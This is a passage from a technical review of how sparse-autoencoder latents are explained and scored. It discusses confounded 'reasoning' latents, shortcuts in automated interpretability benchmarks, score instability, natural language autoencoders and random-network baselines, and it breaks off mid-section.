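Ma and colleagues tested the candidates that did not respond to inserted words in another way. They took up to 20 from each main configuration, 248 in all, and showed Gemini 3 Pro each latent's top tokens and some of the reasoning texts that activated it. Gemini proposed a pattern that the latent might be detecting and then wrote two kinds of text:

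- texts without reasoning that contain the pattern, which count as false positives if the latent's activation exceeds half its maximum on the original reasoning texts;
- paraphrases of the reasoning texts that avoid the pattern, which count as false negatives if the activation stays below 5 percent of that maximum.

Gemini could revise its guess and try again for up to ten rounds, stopping once it had three of each. It then classified each latent as a genuine reasoning latent or a confound. It judged none of the 248 genuine, and was highly confident that 236 were confounds. It also found no genuine reasoning latents among another 117 from Llama 3.1 8B and the Gemma 2 models.

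Latent 4010 of Gemma 3 4B is better explained by the phrase "First, I need to" than by the arithmetic that accompanies it. One of the latent's top examples is a solution to a problem about how many marbles Olivia has if she starts with 7 and finds 2 more, and it repeatedly uses the words "I need to". The latent was just as active on a text that began "First, I need to wipe the table". It was inactive on a paraphrase of the solution that began "Start by noting the 7 marbles Olivia has originally" and added the numbers correctly.

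Other counterexamples are less convincing. For latent 14872, one text that supposedly contains no reasoning describes someone assembling a bookshelf who looks for pre-drilled holes to work out which board goes at the bottom, which is a simple piece of reasoning. For latent 491, one paraphrase only states that ethical risks in AI are greatest when developers collect data. A latent for reasoning might rightly be inactive on this paraphrase, because it gives a conclusion without the steps that led to it.

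The standard is also very demanding. Gemini searches for failures, and even a latent that represents reasoning fairly well might have three of each kind somewhere. Some false negatives may be gaps like those in the previous section, but gaps can't explain the false positives, and a text that produces more than half of a latent's maximum activation is not a marginal failure. A researcher could measure how often the procedure rejects a correct explanation by running it on latents whose meaning nobody disputes.

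The 248 latents show that the label "reasoning" was wrong or incomplete in many cases where the activating examples supported it. They are weaker evidence that no latent for reasoning exists. Ma and colleagues limit their conclusion to single latents selected by this kind of comparison, and say that information about reasoning may be spread over many latents.

### Steering and the theoretical argument

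Ma and colleagues also tried steering, which means adding a latent's direction to the activations while the model runs. They steered Gemma 3 12B with each of the top three candidates, at twice the latent's maximum activation. On 30 problems from AIME, a mathematics competition, accuracy fell from 26.7 percent without steering to 20.0 percent with the first latent and 10.0 percent with the second, and did not change with the third. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, accuracy fell from 37.9 percent to 13.6, 20.2 and 33.3 percent, respectively.

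The abstract describes these changes as minimal, but only the third latent's change was. Guessing among GPQA's four options would give about 25 percent accuracy, so the first two latents probably made the model fail to give usable answers. Steering this strongly might have the same effect in many directions, whatever they represent. The experiment is therefore little evidence about whether these latents represent reasoning.

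The paper's theoretical argument is about why an SAE might pick up a cue and miss the reasoning. It describes the activations on a reasoning text as

$$h = a\,v_1 + b\,g.$$

Here $v_1$ is the direction of a cue that is the same in every reasoning text, such as the word "wait". The vector g represents everything else about the reasoning, which varies from text to text. It spreads evenly over k − 1 other directions, so each receives a random amount with standard deviation $1/\sqrt{k-1}$. Suppose the dictionary contains all k directions, at right angles to one another. With a penalty of λ times the sum of the absolute activations, the best code shrinks the amount in each direction by λ/2, or to zero if the amount is smaller than λ/2.

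Take a = b = 1, λ = 0.4 and 100 directions for g. The cue has size 1 and shrinks to 0.8. The amounts in the other directions are typically about 0.1, below the cut-off of 0.2, so most of them become zero. The code keeps 64 percent of the cue's squared length but only about 1 percent of g's, although the two parts were equally large on average. In general, the expected squared length that survives from g is at most

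$$b^2\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}}\;\frac{e^{-u^2/2}}{u}, \qquad u=\frac{\lambda\sqrt{k-1}}{2b},$$

which falls rapidly as k grows. Ma and colleagues prove a similar result for SAEs that keep only the K largest activations.

The argument assumes that reasoning has no stable direction of its own. If the model had one direction that was active whenever it reasoned, an SAE could keep it as easily as the cue. The theorem therefore shows that if reasoning takes many forms inside the model and a cue takes only one, a search for latents that separate reasoning texts from others will tend to find the cue. It doesn't show that SAEs miss reasoning, and Ma and colleagues present it as motivation for their experiments.

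### Changing one attribute at a time

A paraphrase changes many words at once, so it can be hard to tell which change made the latent inactive. Contrast pairs avoid this problem because the two inputs differ in only one respect. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (Klotz, Dantas and colleagues, 2026) uses such pairs to test SAEs trained on the vision models CLIP and DINOv2. The researchers used an image generator to change one attribute in photographs of birds, such as replacing a plain breast with a spotted one, while keeping the same bird, pose and background. In a second set, they removed one kind of object from a scene. They checked the edits with a classifier and by hand.

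They first matched latents to attributes in ordinary photographs that people had already labelled, choosing up to three latents whose activity best fitted each label. Then they tested whether the matched latents responded to the edits. For each pair, the response to an attribute is 1 if its latents go from inactive to active, −1 if they go from active to inactive, and 0 if nothing changes. With Δ as the average response over all pairs, the score is

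$$\text{TAPAScore} = \Delta_{\text{added}} - \Delta_{\text{removed}}.$$

If the latents for added attributes have an average response of 0.6 and those for removed attributes have an average of −0.5, the score is 1.1. Perfect latents would score 2, and an untrained SAE scored close to zero.

A good match with the labels did not guarantee a response to the edits. For one type of SAE on the bird images, the match improved as the dictionary grew to 2,048 latents, while the TAPAScore peaked early and then fell sharply. On the scenes with several objects, the TAPAScore eventually fell as the dictionary grew for three of the four SAE types, even though the match did not get worse. Confounding could produce this pattern. A latent for a species whose members all have spotted breasts would match the label "spotted breast" in ordinary photographs, but it might not respond when someone paints spots on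 another species.

Klotz and colleagues found a positive correlation between match and TAPAScore across SAEs on the bird images, so the labels had some value as evidence. On the other set, the correlation was about zero for groups of latents and negative for single ones. These dictionaries are small, with at most 4,096 latents, and the latents got their names from labelled photographs rather than from an explainer. But the method carries over to text. A researcher could write each problem in four versions, with and without the reasoning and with and without "I need to", and see whether the latent's activation changes with the reasoning or with the phrase.

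### Whether the cue is part of the concept

Defenders of the reasoning label can reply that a latent might respond both to a cue and to some aspect of reasoning. Ma and colleagues agree, and accept that words can be part of how reasoning is expressed. A language model that writes "First, I need to" may be more likely to produce a plan next, and its later layers might even use a latent for this phrase as a sign that a plan has begun. If so, the activation on "First, I need to wipe the table" would be a misrepresentation, which accounts based on use allow for.

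Even if the reply is correct, someone who wants to detect reasoning can't rely on the label, because latent 4010 would still miss the paraphrased marble problem. The reply could matter to someone who wants to know how the model works. To decide between the two readings, a researcher has to look at what the model does on the counterexamples.

| Test | If the phrase only accompanies reasoning | If the model uses the latent as its sign of reasoning |
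|---|---|---|
| Switch the latent off after "First, I need to wipe the table" | The wording may change, but not how far the text reads like a solution to a problem | The text reads less like a solution to a problem |
| Switch the latent on in the paraphrased marble problem | The answer gets no better | The model makes fewer mistakes or sets out more steps |
| Switch the latent off in the original marble problem | The wording changes but the answer stays right | The model makes more mistakes or leaves out steps |

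The marble problem is too easy to reveal small differences, so the last two tests need to use many harder problems and make the same changes to unrelated latents for comparison. If switching the latent off has no effect, other latents may be carrying the same information. A clear effect on the steps of the solution, beyond the effect on wording, would favour the second reading. Ma and colleagues measured how active the latents were on the counterexamples, not how the model continued them, so their results are consistent with both readings.

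## What automated scores measure besides the explanation

An automated score is often the only evidence published with an explanation. In the hypothetical corpus above, a wrong explanation scored 0.98 because two properties nearly always occurred together. The test texts, the explainer and the scorer also affect the score, so it can be high for reasons unrelated to what the explanation says.

### Scoring well without reading the explanation

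Neuronpedia stores the fuzzing runs behind its scores. Chen examined 1,001 of them, covering 500 random latents from GPT-2 small. A typical run has twenty activating texts and five inactive ones. The software cuts each activating text to 17 tokens around the point where the latent is most active, so the peak falls on the ninth and central token 91 percent of the time. It then marks the most active tokens, which nearly always include the central one. In the inactive texts, the software marks tokens at random but resets the random number generator to the same seed for each text, so the marks fall on the same positions in every inactive text of a run, and almost never on the centre.

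Because of this, a simple rule that answers yes if the ninth token has a mark achieves a balanced accuracy of 0.979, even though it uses neither the explanation nor the text. The language models that read both averaged 0.838.

Neuronpedia does not store which tokens it marked, so Chen rebuilt the marks from the current code and inferred which version and seed the original runs used. A wrong seed would change only the positions of the marks in inactive texts. These texts have 3.6 marks on average, so a mark placed at random would fall on the middle token of the 17 about 21 percent of the time. With random marks, the rule would score 0.880 and beat the language models on 523 of the 1,001 runs, which is not significantly more than half (p = 0.16).

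A second rule, which does not depend on the seed, looks only at the number of marks in a text and scores 0.969. It works because inactive texts get more marks than activating ones (3.6 compared with 1.9). The software counts all active tokens to set the number of marks in inactive texts, but marks only the strongly active tokens in activating texts. The uncertainty therefore affects the exact figure of 0.979 but not the main finding.

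Chen found similar shortcuts in other test sets:

| Test items | Rule | Rule's score | Language models' score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuronpedia, 500 GPT-2 latents | Centre token has a mark | 0.979 | 0.838 |
| The same | Number of marks | 0.969 | 0.838 |
| Neuronpedia, 12 Gemma 2 latents | Number of marks | 0.981 | 0.794 |
| Items built with the current delphi code | One fixed token has no mark | 0.978 | Not available |
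| OpenAI's simulation sets, 400 neurons | Active throughout the first five texts | 0.227 (correlation) | 0.160 (correlation) |

Detection shows its texts without marks, so rules of the first four kinds can't work there. For the delphi items, the software draws the explainer's examples and the test examples with the same seed. As a result, 10 of the 50 test examples for each latent had also gone to the explainer, so they were not held out.

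The last row of the table concerns simulation. OpenAI's sets list the five top-activating texts before the random ones. GPT-4 did not see this order, so it can't have used the rule. But a simulator can gain in a similar way by recognising which texts activate a neuron, without knowing which words do. Chen splits the correlation into two parts to show this:

$$r = r_w\sqrt{(1-\eta^2)(1-\hat\eta^2)} + r_b\,\eta\,\hat\eta.$$

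Here $r_w$ is the correlation within texts, after subtracting each text's average, and $r_b$ is the correlation between the texts' averages. The share of variance between texts is $\eta^2$ for the true activations and $\hat\eta^2$ for the predictions. A simulator that predicts every text's average correctly but doesn't distinguish tokens within a text scores η, which averaged 0.288 on these neurons. A pooled score below that level doesn't show that an explanation picks out the right words, because the score could come from picking out the right texts alone.

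### Whether the scorers used the shortcut

A shortcut in the data does no harm if the scorers ignore it, and the runs Chen checked show no sign that the three language models used as scorers followed the centre rule. Each model scored only 16 texts on which that rule gives the wrong answer. Eleven were activating texts with no mark on the centre, and the models correctly accepted 9, 9 and 10 of them. The other five were inactive texts with a marked centre, and all three models rejected every one. Sixteen texts are too few to reveal a slight tendency to follow the rule.

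It is harder to rule out that the models used the number of marks. They did somewhat better on latents for which the counting rule also did better, with rank correlations of about 0.3, but this may instead be because latents that respond sharply to a few tokens are easier for both the models and the rule.

Chen also tested whether the layout of the texts changes which latents look best. The new test set covered 49 latents and used 64-token windows cut at random from ordinary web text, so the peak could be anywhere. The scorer was Jev, a commercial model that chooses among fixed ratings instead of writing text. The average simulation score was 0.478 on Neuronpedia's texts and 0.331 on the new ones, and scores fell for 44 of the 49 latents. The ranking of the latents stayed mostly the same, with a rank correlation of 0.73 between the two sets.

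The new windows were also longer and included a larger share of random texts, so the shortcut may not explain the whole drop. The test used only one scorer and one SAE, but it suggests that a latent's absolute score is less reliable than a comparison between two latents scored by the same software.

The danger is greater for scorers trained on such data. Chen trained a small model on Neuronpedia's texts to predict where latents are active. It scored 0.526 on latents it had not seen, and the same model trained without explanations scored 0.438, or 83 percent as much. On the randomly cut windows, the version with explanations fell to 0.193.

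### What to report beside a score

Chen proposes two controls. The first is the highest score that any rule from a list fixed in advance achieves on the same items without using the explanation. The second is the scorer's own result when the explanations are shuffled so that each latent gets another's. Chen counts a score as evidence about an explanation only if it beats the best rule and falls to that rule's level or below when the explanations are shuffled.

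| Scorer, on randomly cut windows | Correct explanations | Shuffled explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Jev | 0.331 | 0.013 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.194 | 0.019 |

On these windows, the best rule that predicts activity at the same position for every latent scores 0.015, and both scorers do better. On Neuronpedia's own texts, however, Jev scores 0.478, well below the 0.72 that a simulator gets by always predicting activity on the centre token.

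I think the two controls test different things, and that Chen's standard is too strict if it requires both. Shuffling cut Jev's score on Neuronpedia's texts to about 6 percent of its original value, so most of that score must have depended on the explanations, even though a rule could have scored higher without them. The rule is useful for judging whether a score is high. An accuracy of 0.84 seems high when guessing gives 0.5, but less so when looking at one token gives 0.98.

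Using shuffled explanations as a control has its own weaknesses. A scorer given an irrelevant explanation may answer no to everything and score 0.5, which would hide any use it makes of the marks to settle doubtful cases when the explanation is relevant. The control is also easy to beat. For a latent that responds to "First, I need to", the explanation "reasoning through a problem" would score far better than a random one about Olympic athletes. Beating a random explanation shows that an explanation contains some information about the latent, but comparing it with a close rival is a much better test of whether it names the right property.

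It would be better still to remove the shortcuts. Cutting texts at random positions deals with the centring. For the marks, Chen suggests giving each inactive text the pattern of marks from a randomly chosen activating text of the same latent. If $P_+$ and $P_-$ are the probability distributions of the marks in activating and inactive texts, no rule that reads only the marks can have a balanced accuracy above

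$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big(1+\mathrm{TV}(P_+,P_-)\big),$$

where TV, the total variation distance, is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that never overlap. Copying the patterns makes the distributions identical, so such rules can do no better than guessing. Chen derived this method but did not build a test set with it.

### How much scores depend on the sample

Even without shortcuts, a latent's score depends on choices unrelated to the latent. Van der Ben and colleagues changed the explainer and the body of text, as mentioned earlier, and also drew new random examples and reworded explanations. They tested about 250 latents from each of two models, Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B. The table gives the share of variation in scores that reflects stable differences between latents of Pythia-160M. When this share is near 0, a latent's score under one condition barely predicts its score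 under another. Estimates of the share can fall slightly below zero.

| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random draw of examples | −0.02 | 0.18 | 0.35 |
| Body of text | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.08 |
| Explainer | 0.57 | 0.75 | 0.30 |
| Wording of the explanation | 0.86 | 0.82 | 0.24 |

The first row is the most worrying, because a new draw from the same body of text should not matter. Small tests are one likely cause. Suppose a scorer sees ten activating and ten inactive texts, and judges 80 percent of such texts correctly on average. Chance alone gives its balanced accuracy a standard deviation of about 0.09. If the true scores of different latents have a standard deviation of 0.1, differences in true scores account for only 56 percent of the variance in measured scores. With 100 texts of each kind, they account for 93 percent.

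Fuzzing did badly even when only the wording changed. This is surprising because fuzzing agreed with human ratings better than the other two scores did in the study by Paulo and colleagues described earlier. Both results can be true because a score can be right on average and still vary with wording in single cases, but they make it hard to recommend one score for every purpose.

Averages hide much of this instability. The mean detection score on Pythia-160M stayed between 0.655 and 0.688 across four bodies of text. But when van der Ben and colleagues listed the ten latents with the best simulation scores on each of two general web collections, the lists overlapped less than the 0.4 latents expected on average for two random lists of ten from 250. So anyone who picks the best-scoring latents for closer study may be choosing largely by chance.

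The random draw also affects comparisons between types of SAE. For simulation on Pythia-160M, it accounted for 59 percent of the variance in scores, while the type of SAE accounted for less than 7 percent. On Apertus-8B, the type of SAE never accounted for more than 11 percent. The study used a single scorer and one layer of each model, so these shares could differ with other scorers or layers.

Van der Ben and colleagues recommend repeating an evaluation with several random draws before relying on it. They treat scores as unreliable if less than half of the variation is stable, or if the lists of top latents overlap less than twice as much as expected by chance. Passing this check shows that the scores are repeatable, which the researchers describe as a precondition for validity.

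### Reliable averages that may not be informative

*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) reports a result that seems to contradict this. Chanin, who also led the study of feature absorption, ran SAEBench's tests five times with different seeds on the same dictionary of 65,000 latents. The automated interpretability score averaged 0.839, with a standard deviation of only 0.004. Chanin calculates that a difference of 0.016 between two single runs is large enough to be reliable.

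SAEBench averages over many latents, so a dictionary's average can be very stable even when the scores of its latents are not. If chance shifts each latent's score by about 0.1, it shifts the average of 1,000 latents by only about 0.003. This stability is of little benefit to someone who looks up one latent in a catalogue.

A repeatable average may also fail to distinguish better dictionaries from worse ones. Chanin trained four variants of one type of SAE, three times each with different seeds, and scored them at ten points during training. Only seven of 34 measures separated the variants with confidence, and the automated interpretability score was not one of them. For the rest, differences between variants were small compared with the noise from training seeds and from when the measurement was taken. Two other families of tests in SAEBench, which measure how removing chosen latents affects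 simple classifiers, did worse. At some settings their scores fell as training went on, which would imply that an untrained SAE is better.

The most direct check would be to score SAEs whose correct latents are known. Chanin does this for some of SAEBench's tests, using artificial activations built from 16,384 known directions. Automated interpretability can't be checked this way because it needs real text and the artificial directions have no meaning that words could describe. Chanin points out that any arbitrary but repeatable function of the latents would pass the tests of noise and discrimination. The small standard deviation is therefore good evidence that SAEBench measures something consistently, but no evidence that it measures whether the explanations are true.

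### Scoring latents without explanations

A low score can mean that the latent has no clear meaning, that the explainer described it badly or that the scorer misapplied the description. Paulo and Belrose's intruder test, in which a judge tries to pick the one snippet of five that does not activate the latent, rules out a bad description as a cause. In the published version of their paper, they extend the test with human judges to 105 latents, with an average accuracy of 64 percent, and compare the results with other scores for the same latents.

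| Score | Correlation with human accuracy on the intruder test |
|---|---|
| Intruder test with a language model as judge | 0.75 |
| Similarity of examples | 0.78 |
| Fuzzing | 0.77 |
| Detection | 0.48 |

Comparing the intruder and detection scores can help locate a fault. If judges find the intruder easily but the explanation has a low detection score, the latent has a recognisable pattern that the explanation or the scorer has missed. A better explanation may solve the problem. If judges can't find the intruder either, rewriting the explanation probably won't help, although the latent may still have a pattern that depends on more context than a 32-token snippet contains.

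The second row of the table is a cheaper method that needs no large language model. An embedding model turns each text into a vector so that similar texts point in similar directions. For an activating text q that is not among the examples, the method computes

$$\Delta_+ = \text{average}_{\,e\in E^+}\cos(q,e) - \text{average}_{\,e\in E^-}\cos(q,e),$$

where $E^+$ contains other activating texts, $E^-$ contains inactive ones, and cos is the cosine of the angle between two vectors. A positive value means that q resembles the activating texts more than the inactive ones. The same calculation with an inactive text in place of q shows whether inactive texts resemble one another more, and the final score combines many such comparisons.

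These tests still depend on the judge. Llama 3.1 8B found the intruder only 27 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent for guessing, so using it as the judge would make most latents look meaningless. The embedding model's scores had a correlation of only 0.42 with human accuracy until Paulo and Belrose trained it further on examples from latents with high fuzzing and detection scores. Its later agreement with fuzzing is therefore not entirely independent.

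The positions of the marks may also give the intruder away. The judge sees four snippets with their active tokens marked and an intruder in which the software has marked random tokens. The number of marks is about the same, but their pattern could differ, for instance if a latent is usually active on adjacent tokens. Fuzzing also shows marks and detection does not, which might partly explain why fuzzing agrees much better with the intruder test. A rule that uses only the marks would be a useful comparison for this test too.

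### Checking a description by reconstruction

A newer method tests whether a description contains enough information to rebuild what it describes. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) present it in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. Most of them work at Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) does not describe a single latent. It describes a model's activations on one token at one chosen layer. It has two parts, both adapted from the model under study. The verbalizer receives the activations h and writes a short text. The reconstructor reads only this text and produces an estimate ĥ of the original activations. Training makes the estimate as close to the original as possible, and the usual measure of success is

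$$\text{FVE} = 1-\frac{\mathbb{E}\lVert h-\hat h\rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\lVert h-\bar h\rVert^2},$$

the fraction of variance explained, where $\bar h$ is the average of the activations. It is 1 for perfect reconstruction and 0 for a system that always guesses the average. The three Claude models tested reached about 0.6 to 0.8.

The argument for the method is that if the activations can be rebuilt from a text, the text must contain much of their information. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that they train for reconstruction and not for good explanations, but report that the texts read as plausible interpretations and, by their quantitative evaluations, become more informative during training. Anthropic's announcement of the method, *Natural language autoencoders*, also reports that the explanations improve along with the reconstructions. In one test, an auditing agent with an NLA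 worked out why a model misbehaved without seeing the training data that caused the misbehavior.

Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, object that a successful round trip shows only that the text identifies the activations. In their example, a description lists typical trigger words, such as "sorry", and claims that the model is choosing to break bad news gently. The trigger words alone may be enough to reconstruct the activations. If so, deleting the claim would not lower the score. Replacing it with a false one, such as that the model is estimating the reader's social class, would affect the score only to the extent that the new words changed the reconstruction.

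Fraser-Taliente and colleagues removed single claims from the descriptions and measured how much the reconstruction got worse. Removing true claims hurt it more than removing false ones, and removing false claims related to the text hurt it more than removing unrelated ones. Šekrst and Geld take this as a sign that the reconstructor rewards closeness to the right activations, and that truth helps only because true claims tend to be closest. The trends were noisy, and all the claims were about the text the model was reading, so the experiment did not test claims like the one about breaking bad news gently. The rate of invented details also stayed flat during training, which would be surprising if reconstruction strongly favoured true claims.

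I find the objection convincing about what the score can establish. Suppose the verbalizer copied the text the model had read. The reconstructor is an adapted copy of the same model, so it could probably rebuild the activations very well, even though the copied text explains nothing. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues mention this possibility and say it has not happened so far. They start the verbalizer on summaries written by Claude and penalise it for drifting from that style, so the readable English comes from these measures and not from training for reconstruction.

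The descriptions still have some use despite this objection. Removing true claims from them makes the reconstruction worse, which is some evidence that the reconstructor responds to accurate statements about the text. *How robust are natural language autoencoders*, a follow-up study, calls descriptions "plausible" or "implausible" instead of true or false, because a description that fits the text may still be wrong about the underlying computation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend looking for recurring themes and checking the resulting hypotheses by other methods, as they did in their case studies.

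Explanations of latents have the same weakness. The explanation of latent 5,210 could be extended to "verbs for moving an event to a later time, which the model uses to prepare an apology". A scorer can predict where the latent is active without using the part after the comma, so the score would hardly change if that part were false. Šekrst and Geld suggest reporting the two kinds of claim separately for NLAs. They also suggest editing each claim about what a state does to see whether the reconstruction changes. If it does not, the score does not support that claim. If it does, researchers can add the difference between the two reconstructions to the model's activations and check whether the model's output changes as the claim predicts.

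## Comparison with random networks and random dictionaries

Shuffling explanations shows whether a score depends on their content. It can't show whether the latents reflect anything the language model learned, because an accurate description of a latent in an untrained network would also beat a shuffled one. To test for learning, researchers repeat the whole procedure with a network or a dictionary that has random weights. If explanations score equally well with random weights, a high score isn't evidence that the model learned what the explanation describes.

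### The logic of a random baseline

The idea became well known through research on image classifiers. A saliency map highlights the parts of an image that supposedly mattered most to a classifier's decision. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) tested several methods of drawing these maps. It compared maps from a trained network with maps from an untrained network of the same architecture, and with maps from a network trained on the same images with randomly shuffled labels. If a map shows what a network learned, it should change in both tests, but Guided Backprop's maps hardly changed. They looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple program that finds outlines in an image without using a classifier.

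*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* turns the comparison into a hypothesis test, where the null hypothesis is that a network with random weights would give the same result. Suppose a researcher repeats an analysis on B random networks, and b of them score at least as high as the trained one. The usual p-value for such a test is

$$p=\frac{b+1}{B+1}.$$

Even if no random network matches the trained one, a researcher needs at least 19 random networks to reach the conventional 5 percent significance level. Most studies of SAEs use far fewer, which is enough to reveal a large overlap but not to measure a small difference precisely.

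The same paper calls ruling out such artefacts a low bar. The latents that seemed to represent reasoning came from trained models, and many might well have beaten a random baseline even though their explanations named the wrong property.

### SAEs trained on random networks

Heap, Lawson and colleagues applied this test to SAEs in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They trained SAEs on several versions of each of five Pythia models, which range from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. The versions differ in their weights and in their embeddings, the vectors that a model assigns to tokens before its first layer.

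| Version | What is random |
|---|---|
| Trained | Nothing |
| Before training | All weights, as they stood at the start of training |
| Re-randomised | All weights, drawn again with the same mean and variance as each trained weight matrix |
| Re-randomised except embeddings | The same, but with the trained token vectors |
| Control | The weights are the trained ones, but every token gets a new random vector each time it occurs |

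For 100 latents sampled from each SAE, Llama 3.1 70B wrote explanations and scored them by fuzzing. On the largest model, the scores for the trained and random networks overlapped, while the control scored close to chance. Detection scores followed a similar pattern.

The control shows that the procedure can fail. It also makes the shortcuts described in the previous section a less likely source of the overlap, because a scorer that only followed the positions of the marks could probably have done so in the control too.

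Scores rose with model size in every version except the control, including the random networks, which had learned nothing at any size. Heap and colleagues suspect that latents in larger dictionaries are more specific and therefore easier to predict. A larger model's higher score alone therefore doesn't show that it has clearer concepts than a smaller one.

On the model with a billion parameters, the researchers also trained some SAEs with only twice as many latents as the layer has dimensions, instead of the usual 64 times as many, and with four active latents per token instead of the usual 32. These SAEs reconstructed the activations much less well, but their explanations scored about the same.

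The scores overlapped less on the smallest model, where the random networks scored relatively low, and the gap narrowed as models grew. By most measures, the re-randomised networks resembled the trained network more closely than the network from before training did, perhaps because they kept the scale of the trained weights. The study covers one model family and one explainer, and it repeats the comparison with different random seeds only for the smallest model. With 100 latents per SAE, small differences could easily have gone unnoticed.

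### Why a random network has latents that are easy to explain

Suppose the token "Stark" has a random vector. If the vector stays the same, every "Stark" is the same input to the network and produces similar activations in later layers, even if those layers have random weights too. An SAE can learn a latent for this shared pattern. In the control, "Stark" gets a different vector each time, so there is no shared pattern to learn.

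Heap and colleagues give a simple model of why random layers need not destroy such structure. Let z be a list of mostly zero numbers that records which features of the text are present, and let the columns of a matrix D be the directions of these features. The input to a layer is then x = Dz plus some noise. If the layer multiplies x by a random matrix W, the result is

$$Wx=(WD)\,z+W\cdot\text{noise}.$$

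The features now have the directions in WD instead of D, but z is still the same sparse list, so an SAE could in principle recover it from either the input or the output. Real layers are not linear, but in small experiments, random two-layer networks seemed to make their inputs even easier to express with a few active latents. The researchers do not determine whether random language models mainly preserve the sparse structure of text or add to it.

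To see what kind of latents the random networks had, they measured how widely each latent's activity spreads over different tokens. If $p_t$ is the share of a latent's total activation in its top examples that falls on token t, its token entropy in bits is

$$H=-\sum_t p_t\log_2 p_t.$$

A latent that is active only on "Stark" has an entropy of 0. A latent whose activation is spread equally over eight different tokens has an entropy of 3 bits.

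Latents of random networks generally had low entropy, meaning that they responded to one token or a few. In the trained network, entropy rose from layer to layer. In the largest model, explanations of the random networks' latents tended to score worse as entropy rose, but some latents in the trained network responded to many different tokens and still had explanations that predicted them well. This difference is visible in the plots of individual latents but not in the average scores.

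Entropy alone does not measure how abstract a latent is. The control had the highest entropy, but its latents had no pattern to explain. Conversely, a latent that is active only on "Stark", and only in texts about the comic-book character, has an entropy of 0 even though it depends on context.

### Whether the explanations of random latents are false

The paper's examples of latents from random networks show how the explainer described single-token latents. Some explanations are shortened here.

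| Token in the top examples | Explanation |
|---|---|
| "papers" | The word "papers", referring to academic papers, court documents or printed materials |
| "small" | Adjectives of size, or nouns for things described by their size |
| "lat", as in "latimes" and "Dovlatov" | Common nouns, proper nouns or adjectives found in various contexts |
| "Stark", as in "Starkville" and "Tony Stark" | Nouns for people or entities with authority over something |

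The first explanation is roughly true, even though the network was untrained. The second is too broad, the third gives almost no information, and the fourth is wrong. A better explainer could have given a short, accurate description in all four cases by naming the token.

A high score for "the word 'papers'" can therefore be an accurate measure of how well the explanation predicts when the latent is active. Of the five claims that "represents" can be used to make, the first three concern a latent's activity and information, and they can be true of a random network. The last two concern how the model uses the latent and what training did, and they fail here because there was no training. An automated score that is equally high in trained and random networks can support only the first three claims.

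This distinction matters less to someone searching for texts about papers than to someone who wants to know what a model has learned. The latter could compare a latent with similar random ones. Latent 5,210 is active on "postponed", "delayed" and "pushed back", so the relevant comparison is with random-network latents that respond to at least as many different tokens. If hardly any of those have explanations that score as well, the score is evidence of learning. The average over all latents obscures this because so many latents in the random sample respond to only one token.

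People who work on SAEs made a similar argument when the first version of the paper appeared in 2025 under the more provocative title "Sparse autoencoders can interpret randomly initialized transformers". In a forum discussion, *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*, one commenter notes that single-token latents are the easiest to explain, since the hypothesis is only that the latent is active on that token. Another reply attributes the problem to how SAEs are evaluated, not to the SAEs themselves. The revised paper takes much the same position. It claims only that average scores are insufficient evidence that SAEs have found what trained models learn, and explicitly does not claim that SAEs miss it.

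### Tests that do separate trained and random networks

The forum discussion also quotes a 2023 experiment in which Anthropic researchers trained an SAE on a one-layer language model with random weights. Many latents responded to single tokens, such as "span", "file" and "nature". Others were active in seemingly arbitrary parts of recognisable contexts, such as computer code, and the researchers could not find sensible interpretations for them. According to Heap and colleagues, automated scores also separated the trained and random versions of that model well. They see this as consistent with their own results, in which the gap was largest for small models.

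The difference is even clearer in chess. Shi and colleagues describe a study of SAEs on a model trained to predict chess moves. The researchers knew the board position at every point, and they measured how well single latents could classify properties of the board (coverage) and how well selected latents could reconstruct the position.

| Model | Coverage | Board reconstruction |
|---|---|---|
| SAE on the trained model | 0.48 | 0.85 |
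| SAE on a random model | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| Linear probes on the trained model | 0.98 | 0.98 |

A latent that responds to the latest move can't reconstruct the board, because the position depends on all the moves so far. A random network preserves the moves but has not learned to work out their combined effect. Heap and colleagues suggest another reason why chess differs from language. Words for a concept such as "serendipitous" are rare, so the sparsity of text already matches the sparsity of its meaning to some extent. A useful chess concept such as a knight fork need not be rare in the same way.

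Even in the chess test, easy answers could raise the score. At the first layer, where the model had little information about the board, the reconstruction score was 0.52 when the researchers counted pieces on their starting squares, but 0.01 when they left those squares out. A comparable test for language models would use properties that no small set of tokens reveals, such as whether a later sentence contradicts an earlier one. If explanations still scored well on a random network for such properties, the scoring would be seriously flawed.

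### Dictionaries with random parts

A random network has both random activations and a dictionary trained on them. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, keep the trained language model and randomise part of the SAE instead. They compare ordinary SAEs with three baselines:

- **Frozen decoder:** each latent has a fixed random direction in activation space, while training adjusts the encoder.
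- **Soft-frozen decoder:** each direction starts at random and can change, but must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its start.
- **Frozen encoder:** the directions that decide when latents respond are random and fixed, while training adjusts the activation thresholds and the decoder.

Their main experiments use a middle layer of Gemma 2 2B, with 73,728 latents, of which about 160 are active per token. They sampled 200 latents from each SAE. For each latent, GPT-4o-mini wrote an explanation based on up to 15 top-activating texts, then used it to sort 50 active texts from 50 random inactive ones. Average accuracy was 0.90 for an ordinary SAE and 0.88 for its soft-frozen version. For the frozen encoder, roughly 30 percent of latents scored above 0.7. Some of the explanations sound abstract, such as "time-related expressions indicating future events and deadlines", but the researchers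 chose these examples from the highest-scoring latents.

The difference between 0.90 and 0.88 comes from a single training run of each SAE. If the scores of individual latents have a standard deviation of 0.1, sampling 200 latents from each SAE gives the difference a standard error of 0.01. A small advantage for ordinary SAEs is therefore plausible, but this experiment can't establish it.

### How random the soft-frozen decoder is

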